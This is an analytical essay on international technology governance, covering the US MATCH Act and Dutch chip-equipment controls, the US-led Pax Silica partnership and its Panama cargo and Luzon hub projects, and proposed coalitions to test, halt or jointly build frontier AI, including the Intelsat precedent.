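The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. The Dutch government began lobbying against it in June. When EU trade ministers met on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch, and several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, who joined by video. Xinhua reported that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." He added that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage".

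The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left for Washington on 9 December, with a vote possible that week, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). Four years earlier, he had asked in parliament what the government had agreed and received no answer.

The bill would probably not be disastrous for ASML while demand for chips is so high, though a Dutch lawmaker said it would be. Morningstar, an investment research firm, estimated that it threatened €5–7 billion of sales, or 15 to 21 per cent of ASML's €32.7 billion in 2025, but thought ASML could sell most of the affected machines elsewhere. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a higher figure of up to $9 billion.

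### Does consent under pressure count as membership?

A government's consent can be meaningful even when it is given under pressure. Western European countries joined CoCom while they depended on American aid, but they later voted in it and blocked proposals they disliked. Whether a government was pressured is a less useful test than whether its refusal would have made any difference.

By that test, Dutch consent in January 2023 was fairly real. The Netherlands had refused to act with the United States in October 2022, and it had its own policy on chip exports, adopted two years earlier. Most DUV machines could still go to China, and Schreinemacher described the new list as "surgical". Outsiders cannot see the terms of the understanding, which might show how much the Dutch had changed the American proposal or what the Americans had threatened.

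The NXT:1980 is a more doubtful case. The Netherlands had left the machine off its list, the United States claimed control of it anyway, and the Dutch added it eleven months later. By then, if the Dutch had refused, Washington would have kept licensing sales to advanced factories, and the trade would have been no freer. Klever may have had good security reasons, but the decision alone does not show whether this was so.

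Under the MATCH Act, a Dutch refusal would change almost nothing. The Netherlands would be more a place where American policy applied than a member of a coalition, though it could choose to have its own officials administer that policy. Dutch voters could dismiss the minister who signed the order, but not the members of Congress who decided its contents. European governments told their companies to defy the American pipeline ban in 1982, but ASML would find it harder to defy American controls because it cannot easily replace its American parts.

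Compulsion can help an ally because, as Bown points out, blaming American policy may sometimes protect the Dutch and Japanese economies from Chinese retaliation. Blaming the United States also gives ministers an excuse at home, which makes it harder for their parliaments to hold them responsible.

### China's own controls

China's objections are similar to the Dutch ones. The state media article *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026) accuses Washington of using domestic law to dictate the policies of sovereign states. Chinese regulations of April 2026 allow the government to retaliate against foreign measures whose reach abroad it considers unlawful. A company that obeyed the MATCH Act could therefore face retaliation in China.

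China has also made this kind of claim. In October 2025 it announced that some foreign-made products would need a Chinese licence if certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. It suspended the rule a month later, during a truce with the United States.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to install a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use one through a website or an app. Technology already public would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

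Foreign companies could at least read this list in draft, whereas Chinese chipmakers first saw the American rules of October 2022 when the Commerce Department issued them. But the draft already requires exporters to register any transfer of the listed technologies in advance until the final version takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

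## Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led partnership on the supply chains behind AI, from mines and power stations to chip factories and data centres. The US State Department launched it in December 2025, and its founding declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026. The name combines "pax", the Latin word for peace, with "silica", the mineral from which chipmakers obtain silicon.

Pax Silica's members publish what they sign but promise very little in it. The 2023 understanding on chip equipment, by contrast, changed what companies could sell, although the three governments never published its terms. Pax Silica is more likely to affect outsiders through the projects the United States arranges under its name, which include a cargo-checking system in Panama and an industrial hub in the Philippines. Tens of thousands of people have protested against the hub.

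### Seven founders, then rapid growth

Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed the declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). Canada, Taiwan, the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, attended without signing. *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* (NE Global) lists the Netherlands and the UAE as founders, but neither is on the Australian government's list.

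The UAE and Qatar joined in January 2026. India followed in February, during an international AI summit it hosted. At a second Washington summit in June, Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who designed the partnership, announced nine more parties: the European Commission, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama. That brought the total to 22, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The Commission signed on behalf of the whole EU, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) also lists Finland, Norway, the Philippines and Sweden as members.

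Other counts differ. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports ten new members that week instead of nine. The figure of 25 for August comes from ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by an American think tank. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, which would match ITIF's figure if ITIF included the EU but not Taiwan. Sources that give a larger number of founders, such as the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026), which gives eleven, have probably included later arrivals.

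Thirty-five governments signed a separate statement on AI in June, and some accounts mistakenly give that number as Pax Silica's membership. One is Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026), which also reports that Bahrain signed the statement although Pax Silica had not admitted it. A treaty normally has a depositary, which keeps the official list of parties and settles questions about membership.

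### Two versions of the founding declaration

In the declaration, members share a "vision" of closer economic partnership. They encourage joint projects in almost everything AI depends on, including minerals, energy, chips, data networks and frontier models. They want to rely less on suppliers that could exploit their position, and to protect private investment from dumping and overcapacity. They also recognise the importance of working together when enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology.

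The Pax Silica declaration places no obligations on its signatories. They affirm, recognise, believe, encourage and seek. The closest they come to a promise is that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. A government that gave no access could reply that it had tried, or that the partner was not "trusted", a term the text does not define. The declaration also contains no deadlines, sums of money or penalties.

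At least two versions of the text are in circulation. NE Global printed one after the launch, and a milder one is on an official Lithuanian website as Government of Lithuania's *Pax Silica Declaration*. They differ in these places:

| Subject | Version printed by NE Global | Version published by the Government of Lithuania |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | A paragraph recalling his call for new economic alliances | No mention |
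| Dependencies to reduce | "Coercive" ones | "Excessive" ones |
| Overcapacity | "State-backed" | No description |
| Threats to sensitive technology | Undue control by "countries or entities of concern" | Undue control, by nobody in particular |
| Non-market practices | Those "of third countries" | Those of any country |
| Data networks | "Only" trusted ones, free from control by countries of concern | Trusted ones |

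The milder version leaves out the paragraph on Trump, and its other changes mostly remove hints at China. A government that preferred this version could tell Beijing that it had signed nothing against anyone. It is unclear which governments signed which version. The text that Australia published the day after the launch also leaves out the paragraph on Trump, so part of the milder wording was probably there from the start.

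Treaties also allow signatories' commitments to differ, but governments usually have to record the differences as formal reservations that anyone can look up. With Pax Silica, a member of parliament who wants to know whether the government has agreed to keep "entities of concern" out of its data centres must first find out which text the minister signed.

### The June statement on regulating AI

The separate statement of June 2026 deals directly with AI policy. Thirty-five governments signed it, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026). In the official text, the ministry's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, they support policies that advance innovation and promote investment, and "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies, workers and communities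 can test, deploy and expand AI that is secure and trusted.

MLex summarises this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, which overstates the text. The signatories express support and aims rather than commitments, and the statement contains no mention of strict regulation and no request to repeal any law. A government with a demanding AI law could sign it sincerely if it believed that clear rules attract investors.

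Apart from the words "secure" and "trusted", the statement contains nothing about the dangers of AI. It does not mention safety testing, compensation for people harmed by AI, or any way for them to complain.

Even a statement this soft could affect national laws. Suppose a member country's parliament is considering a bill that would make AI developers pay for damage their models cause. A developer could remind the trade minister of the statement and ask why the country was abandoning a pro-growth approach. The minister would have no legal duty to give way, but might not want to quarrel with the United States, which also chooses where to put its projects. Voters could follow the debate on the bill, but they may never have heard of the statement. In the hostile British commentary *Pax Silica a vehicle for vassalage*, Howell (2026) found no sign that Parliament had debated even the founding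 declaration before Britain signed it.

The 35 governments also plan to explore exporting "our AI stack" together. A stack is the full set of technologies from chips and data centres to models and applications, and American companies supply much of it. Three months earlier, Carnegie Endowment (2026) had described Pax Silica as apparently the front end of an American effort to promote its own stack, and the June text fits that description. Members may still benefit, since a country without advanced chips has to buy them somewhere, but the arrangement also makes them customers of the partnership's organiser.

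### What ten governments agreed in San Francisco

On 15 November 2026, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the seven founders plus Qatar, the UAE and India, which had joined in January and February. Maxwell (2026) reported in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden would probably sign within days.

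The declaration describes two categories of things the signatories want to protect, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which relies on the State Department's account. The first is sensitive technology, which covers anything whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor a military advantage or "undue economic leverage", including materials, software, components and know-how. The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that connect them.

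The economic part of the definition is very broad, because a country could gain leverage from almost any product that is hard to replace, even one with no military use. When the Dutch government restricted chip-making equipment, its wish to preserve technological leadership raised the same difficulty.

The ten governments also proposed five working groups, on:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of advanced AI in major industries
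- cooperation along the supply chain
- "safe harbours" and security hubs for supply chains
- the security and resilience of AI.

The State Department said the declaration turned shared principles into "a working partnership with a common baseline". But Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out that the declaration creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty duties. Any such measure would need a later decision by the participants.

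Those later decisions may be hard for outsiders to trace. If the ten governments describe sensitive technology the same way, their officials can then write matching national control lists, as several governments did for quantum computers. Outsiders would again have no common decision to challenge. Published accounts of the groups do not mention any arrangement for outsiders to read or comment on drafts.

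Neither Panama nor the Philippines was among the ten, although both have agreed to host Pax Silica projects and one of the working groups will deal with hubs. They joined the partnership later than the ten and so far have a smaller role in designing it.

### How the partnership is run

The United States decides which governments to approach. In remarks that the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published in early 2026, Helberg divided the work into membership, policy and projects. He said talks were continuing with governments in Europe, Asia and the Americas that had "unique capabilities", and promised working groups that would draw on each partner's expertise. The State Department hosted the June summit, and Helberg chaired it.

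The founding declaration and the June statement contain no voting rule, entry criteria, secretariat or complaint procedure, and the published accounts of the San Francisco Declaration mention none. A country that wants to join therefore has no conditions to meet, while an applicant to the Wassenaar Arrangement can at least argue that it meets the published criteria. Canada attended the launch as a guest and, by Bean's account, was still outside after the June summit. The declaration does not explain why Kazakhstan joined and Canada did not, and outsiders cannot tell from it whether Canada wanted to join.

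Much of the substance is in separate agreements between the United States and one or two members. India and the United States announced an AI partnership in February that builds on the declaration, according to NDTV's *India, US Unveil Ambitious AI Pact To Shape Global Tech Order*. In June the United States announced a joint economic security zone with Kazakhstan and held a first three-way economic dialogue with Israel and the UAE. Members also talk to one another, as when the UAE's delegation met about a dozen of them at the summit. But a member that dislikes the partnership's direction has no vote, so it has to persuade Washington or stay out of a project.

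Companies can influence the partnership more easily than most other outsiders. Some took part in sessions of the June summit. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, had proposed a system in February to track continuously where advanced American chips are, who controls them and how they are used. It offered the system as a model for other partner countries, according to Middle East AI News. If those countries adopted it, a company from an early member would have helped to write rules that later members had to accept. The early manufacturers gained a similar advantage in GSM through their patents.

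The US Congress has the most leverage of any legislature because the projects need American money. On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add to it. Bureaucracy Times, a small American news site, could not establish in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. A Senate committee has asked the department for a strategy that covers Pax Silica. Congress's control over funding is what Grant and Keohane call fiscal accountability, which serves the people who pay. Other members' parliaments have no similar leverage, and the European Parliament did not get a vote on the Pax Silica texts, as it had on ACTA, because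 they are not binding.

### Too exclusive or too loose?

Chinese critics object that the partnership is a bloc. Ten days after the San Francisco signing, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" in the name of security and of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain.

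The charge that Pax Silica excludes China is fair, since China has no way to join and members plainly hope to depend less on China. The charge of "blockading" is harder to support, because the declarations do not prohibit any sale. The American chip controls do prohibit sales, but they existed before Pax Silica and would continue without it.

Western critics mostly have the opposite worry, that Pax Silica will achieve too little. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*, written soon after the launch, called the choice of partners haphazard and the omissions worrying, including those of Taiwan, the EU and India. It also pointed out that in the week of the first summit the American government announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 AI chips to China, which was at odds with the partnership's aims. The Strategist's *Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater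 economic security* asked whether the partnership would change what companies produce and where they invest, or become another well-intentioned declaration.

Bean lists the main complaints about Pax Silica, that it is non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership, but still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind. Its looseness has helped it grow from seven signatories to 25 in about eight months, whereas the Wassenaar Arrangement has added nine members in thirty years. Helberg told Jewish Insider that Israel and Qatar had never before signed the same document within one framework, and argued that shared supply chains mattered more to them than shared ideologies. A treaty with enforceable duties would probably not have attracted both.

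Pax Silica's growth is weak evidence of success because joining requires so little. The EU could sign the declaration without changing any of its regulations. The coalition's early omissions became less serious as the EU and India joined, so the more lasting objection is that members don't have to do anything. Whether that objection holds depends on the coalition's projects, which involve money, land and cargo.

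### Pax Pass and the cargo scheme in Panama

At the June summit, Helberg announced PaxPass, an application to speed up the movement of "the critical goods that power the AI economy", and a $50 million American commitment to finance it. He also announced a service for partners that ship valuable AI products through Panama. On 12 August, the State Department invited bids to build a cargo-verification platform that would start in Panama. Bureaucracy Times calls this platform the Silicon Highway. It is very likely the project Helberg announced in June, because the place, purpose and amount all match.

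The platform would combine cargo manifests, customs declarations and shipping records. It would use cryptography to confirm that a shipment's records are genuine, and AI to estimate the risk that the shipment is not what it appears to be. Qualifying cargo would pass through customs faster, and officials could focus inspections on the rest. The system could help them catch smuggled chips, for example, without opening every container.

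Funding of up to $50 million covers both the trial in Panama and a possible extension to other countries. A figure of $50 billion would be 200 times the planned fund for the whole partnership, so it must be an error. Even the $50 million is uncertain, because the public grant listing put the estimated total funding at $0, though that may be a clerical error. Bidders had only eight days to apply, which probably favoured companies that already knew about the project. By 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had found no record of a winner or of any spending, but it said an award might exist outside public records.

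No shipper would have to join, but a voluntary scheme of this kind can still put pressure on those who stay out. If a port handles 1,000 containers a day and has enough staff to inspect 100, each container has a 10 per cent chance of inspection. Suppose the owners of 600 containers then join the scheme, and officials inspect only 1 per cent of those, or six. If they use the remaining 94 inspections on the 400 containers outside the scheme, the chance for each of these rises to almost 24 per cent. The outsiders' goods are then delayed more often, even though the rules for them have not changed.

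Buyers who want reliable delivery might then require verified cargo in their contracts, and insurers might charge more for unverified cargo. If other ports adopted the platform, a chip-equipment maker could have no practical way to ship without it. A government could then make verification a legal requirement, pointing out that nearly everyone already complied. Harmonised standards in the EU, which are also formally voluntary, put similar pressure on manufacturers. No government has announced such a requirement for Pax Pass, and the scheme may never grow large enough for one to make sense.

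Companies outside the scheme would need to know how to qualify and how to correct a mistake. Suppose the software repeatedly marks a Brazilian exporter of refined minerals as high-risk because it confuses the company with one of a similar name. Customs decisions would remain subject to national law, so the exporter could complain to the Panamanian authorities. But officials there might know only that the score was high, while the contractor who could explain it answered to the State Department. Bureaucracy Times raises the same concerns about errors and companies that do not get trusted status. It finds that the department's guidance to bidders covers conflicts of interest and technical standards but leaves some final safeguards undecided.

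Access to the data also matters, because shipping records show who buys from whom and in what quantities. CoCom members suspected one another's industry advisers of learning trade secrets from export requests that arrived one at a time. A shared cargo platform would hold far more commercial information, and because ships from all over the world pass through Panama, some of it would be about companies from countries outside Pax Silica.

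### The industrial hub in Luzon

The Pax Silica project with the clearest effect on ordinary people is a large manufacturing and data hub that the Philippine government has agreed to develop in New Clark City. The site is on the island of Luzon, about two hours from Manila. Howell gives its area as 4,000 acres, which is consistent with Maxwell's figure of roughly 3,000 football fields if Maxwell means American football fields.

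Protesters gathered outside the American embassy in Manila on 13 August 2026, and by the San Francisco signing in November tens of thousands of people were protesting. More than 70 organisations have formed a Network Opposed to Pax Silica. Farmers, students and activists fear that the hub will strain limited supplies of water and electricity and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people, according to Maxwell, who draws on New York Times reporting.

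Official figures lend some support to the concern about water. The government estimates that the hub could use up to 90 million litres a day, enough for 600,000 people if each uses 150 litres a day at home. Whether this would cause a shortage depends on where the water comes from and how much the hub can recycle. Residents can check and dispute the estimate, but they would also need to know who has priority in a drought, how many families would have to move, and what those families would receive.

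This appears to be a case of internal accountability, because the people affected are citizens of a member state and can vote against the politicians who agreed to the hub. Philippine law also gives them a stronger right than anything in Pax Silica's texts. Since 1997 it has required projects on ancestral land to have the free, prior and informed consent of the Indigenous communities whose land it is. How much this helps the Ayta depends on whether the authorities recognise the site as Ayta ancestral land and how fairly officials seek their consent.

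The United States designed the partnership and wants the hub, but Filipinos cannot vote for or against the American officials responsible. That may be why protesters went to the embassy. Howell, who opposes the partnership, also reports controversy over possible American sovereignty over the site, but presents this only as a possibility. If the United States gained such legal authority, residents might no longer be able to rely on Philippine courts and inspectors. The land's exact legal status would determine where a displaced family could take its case.

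Residents near where the ten governments met could object more easily than the protesters in Luzon. In October 2026, San Francisco and Oakland temporarily stopped approving new data centres, and Oakland later extended its pause to October 2027. A report for San Francisco's planning department warned that one 50-megawatt data centre could use as much electricity as 25,000 homes. The residents raised some of the same objections as the protesters, but their city governments could halt construction and had not already promised another country that it would go ahead.

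## Coalitions to test and limit frontier AI

Pax Silica's members want to build and sell more AI. Other coalitions, most of them only proposed, would test or restrain frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The main one already operating is a network of ten government testing bodies, which cannot order anyone to do anything. Some proposals go much further. Under one, an American or Chinese inspector could stop a university in a third country from training a model.

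### The network of government institutes

Government institutes and offices from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The members described themselves as technical organisations in their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They compare ways of measuring what a model can do and how it fails.

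In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier that year. The announcement presents testing mainly as a way to win public trust and speed up the adoption of AI, an emphasis close to that of the pro-growth statement from Pax Silica's summit six months later.

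The members have run several tests together. Before the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B that measured its general knowledge, its ability in several languages, and how often it made things up when answering from a text. Small differences in method changed the scores. In a second exercise, led by Singapore and Japan, testers put harmful requests to two models in ten languages. The safeguards were on average somewhat weaker outside English, and automatic graders disagreed with human ones often enough that the testers advised keeping people involved. A third exercise, in 2025, covered agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools.

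The first two exercises used models that anybody can download, so the institutes did not need a developer's permission. Most of the strongest models cannot be downloaded, and an institute that wants to test one before its release usually needs the company's agreement.

The network finished its first guidance on good practice in 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul that companies and civil society groups also attended. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by the British institute AISI, explains that the guidance is for independent testers. It covers how to choose a test, make results comparable and draw out a model's full ability, and what records to keep. Members have also published their own papers. The Canadian institute argues that testers should disclose as much as they can about their aims and methods, but hold back details that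 would help someone build a weapon or let a developer train a model on the test questions.

Outsiders can read the network's conclusions, but few help to reach them. The network had the same ten members in 2026 as in 2024. China, India, all of Latin America and every African country except Kenya are outside it. Their exclusion matters little while the guidance is voluntary. It would matter more if governments made the network's methods a condition for selling AI, because a developer in São Paulo would have to pass a test designed by ten other governments. The WTO's principles for international standards would favour giving such a developer notice and a chance to comment.

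### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country or institution. They summarize the evidence on non-military AI each year but don't recommend policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The General Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

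The secretary-general proposed the panel's members after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The two votes against came from Paraguay and the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

The UN panel's membership is far more open than that of the institutes' network, but the panel has no laboratory and no right to examine a company's model, so its experts have to rely largely on what developers and testers publish. Brazil, for instance, has a say in who sits on the panel, but the panel may use measurements from institutes in which Brazil has no say.

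### A halt governed by two states

Neither the network nor the UN can stop a company from training a model. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for a coalition that could do so. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States and believe that AI much more capable than people at every mental task could cause human extinction. Their agreement would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades. They concede that the political will for this does not exist and offer the text as an eventual goal.

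The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations. It prohibits training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, requires approval for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leaves smaller ones unsupervised. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so the draft would have prohibited it. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility open to inspectors.

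Article III sets up the coalition's government, headed by an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The Council sets policy, adopts the budget, and approves surprise inspections. It also appoints, and can dismiss, the director-general of a Coalition Technical Body, which does the daily work. The Council decides by consensus, and each of its members can veto the Technical Body's decisions. The Council may add members, and it may invite other states of its choosing to join a debate and see secret information.

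The two founders would also pay for the coalition, since its regular budget comes from Council members. This spares poorer countries the expense but leaves them without a funder's leverage.

In CoCom, a veto kept the embargo in place. Here, a veto would mostly preserve the limits the founders first agreed on, whether the proposal was to raise or lower them. Suppose a new algorithm lets developers build dangerous models with fewer operations, and the director-general responds by lowering the upper limit from 10<sup>24</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The change can take effect at once if delay would be a security risk, but it lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Either founder could therefore restore the old limit by withholding approval, and could also block a proposal to raise it. This makes the starting numbers very important, and Scher and colleagues describe theirs as guesses.

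Article IV has the most direct effect on people in other countries. If a Brazilian university wanted to train a Portuguese-language model with 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, which would take about five weeks on 16 H100s, Brazil would have to report the run in advance and give the Technical Body access to all the code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would then visit the site, and training could not begin until they had approved it in writing. Either country's inspectors could refuse or demand changes, and the article does not require them to give reasons. The Technical Body can exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology, but the founders can also veto these exemptions.

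Brazil might challenge a refusal through the dispute process in Article XI. But Article I describes that process as a way to minimise unnecessary "Protective Actions", the measures that states may take against a suspected violator. It may therefore be little use to a university that only wants its application reconsidered. Training beyond the limits without permission would be dangerous, because under Article II the coalition would presume it was an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the university had intended.

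Staying out would not help either. Only members may own or operate chips that could, without supervision, lead to superintelligence, and they would use export controls to deny these chips to everyone else. They could impose sanctions on a state that tried to develop superintelligence anyway, then take stronger measures to disrupt its work. A state that withdrew would face the same treatment. A government's consent to join would therefore mean less than in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where non-members may ignore the control list.

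Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China does not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors without becoming a party, as it does with nuclear safeguards. Taiwan would then have some of the heaviest duties in the system but no formal say.

Scher and colleagues defend the concentration of power on the grounds that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and that one with few decision-makers can adapt quickly. They also argue that a halt has to cover every country, because a single project anywhere could endanger everyone. If they are right about the danger, this is a strong reason not to let states opt out, but a weaker reason to deny them a vote. They compare the Executive Council to the board of governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees nuclear inspections.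 The agency's full membership elects 22 of that board's 35 members.

The draft is also better at stopping one founder from cheating the other than at stopping them from acting together. If the United States and China both decided that superintelligence had become worth the risk, they could raise the limits by consensus. The other parties would by then have put their own chips under inspection, and they would have no vote on a decision that, according to the draft, could kill their citizens. Grant and Keohane's warning about collusion in small groups applies here, although rivalry between the two countries makes collusion less likely.

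The text sets no date for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending it, including a research field with years of success at making AI systems do what people want, but leave the details to the governments. Because the Council determines overall policy, the founders would presumably judge whether the conditions were met.

### An allied project to build frontier AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a coalition that would build frontier AI instead of prohibiting it. The United States, its allies and private companies would pool the largest training runs in a joint project at highly secure sites. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that this could be more legitimate, safer and less open to misuse than leaving the work to big technology companies or one state.

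Three other institutions would accompany the project. National regulators would supervise large training runs. An International AI Agency, which could grow out of the institutes' network, would check those regulators and help spread the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would bar countries from importing the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation.

The coalition's leverage would come from controlling access to AI chips. Belfield points out that each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A small coalition could therefore deny chips to outsiders more effectively than the nuclear suppliers can deny equipment.

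Countries outside the alliance would have a clearer route to chips than under the draft by Scher and colleagues, because a certificate depends on how a government regulates AI rather than on whether it belongs to the project. They would also gain an inspector that is separate from the project's builders and could in principle criticise them. Its independence would depend on who ran it. An agency that grew out of a network of ten like-minded members might be reluctant to fail a project that most of those members had paid for.

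The order of the steps favours the allies. They would agree on a pilot, carry it out, increase the investment and absorb the remaining projects, and only then seek agreements with adversaries. By that point the founders would have settled who votes and who owns the results, so China could negotiate the terms of coexisting with the project but would have little influence over its design.

### Intelsat and the promise to renegotiate

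Supporters of such a project need to explain how allies, and later outsiders, could gain influence over something the United States starts. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) finds an answer in the consortium that built the first global system of communications satellites. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all mental work of economic value.)

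The United States had a large lead in communications satellites in the early 1960s and could have built a system alone. But it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it needed foreign countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them. In 1964 it set up Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. It preferred a small group of founders because this was faster, and it expected poorer countries to accept its terms later.

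Each member's votes depended on how much it used the system. The founders estimated this at first from international telephone traffic, and also counted long-distance calls within a country, such as those between Hawaii and the American mainland. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent. All later entrants together could hold no more than 17 per cent, however many joined, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion to make room. Forethought puts the resulting American minimum at 50.5 per cent. (These figures don't quite fit, since 83 per cent of 60.1 is 49.9. A starting share of about 61 per cent would fit better.)

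Fourteen kinds of important decision, however, needed more than a majority. They required the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 per cent between them, so the Americans needed the support of at least one European country. If members could not agree on certain matters, including budgets and launches, within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent, and Europe could no longer block a decision. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

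The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The 1964 agreement obliged the United States to convene talks on a permanent one, which had to be open to every member of the ITU and let all parties contribute to policy. The talks began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in 1973:

| | Interim terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 60.1 per cent at first, with a floor of 50.5 | No more than 40 per cent |
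| Manager | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Equal votes for states | None | One vote each in an assembly, alongside bodies with weighted votes |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed under a set procedure |

Among these coalitions, Intelsat is the clearest example of a dominant founder, the United States, giving up control on schedule. The members had to renegotiate the arrangement by a set date, a commitment to which the others could hold the United States, and any ITU member could join. Neither the draft by Scher and colleagues nor Pax Silica's founding declaration contains a similar promise to share power.

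The promise is less certain to work for AI. The United States still needed its partners in 1969, because a satellite network is little use without ground stations and customers abroad. The first country to control AGI might need its partners much less by the date of the talks, and could have far more to lose by honouring the bargain. Forethought acknowledges that the stakes and the military uses are greater for AI, but replies that the United States depends more on allies for AI than it did for satellites. That is true of chip-making equipment today. Allies would be safer if they kept their leverage as the project succeeded, for instance by keeping some of the computing power on their own soil.

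Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* builds on the Intelsat precedent and includes draft treaty text. A small group of democracies would found the project, and the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. Members would ban frontier training outside it. The project is meant to have a monopoly while making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Intelsat had a near-monopoly for over a decade, but the Soviet Union was free to start a rival and did so in 1971. Under the proposed ban, a country that disliked its share of the votes could not start a rival.

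Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, prefers a model close to present practice, in which companies develop AGI and people around the world can buy shares in them. He offers it mainly for comparison with the alternatives. Shareholders can vote and sell their shares, so this is market accountability in Grant and Keohane's sense. It extends across borders more easily than a treaty, but influence depends on wealth, and most people whom AGI would affect own no shares in these companies.

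### Limits agreed among companies

In June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

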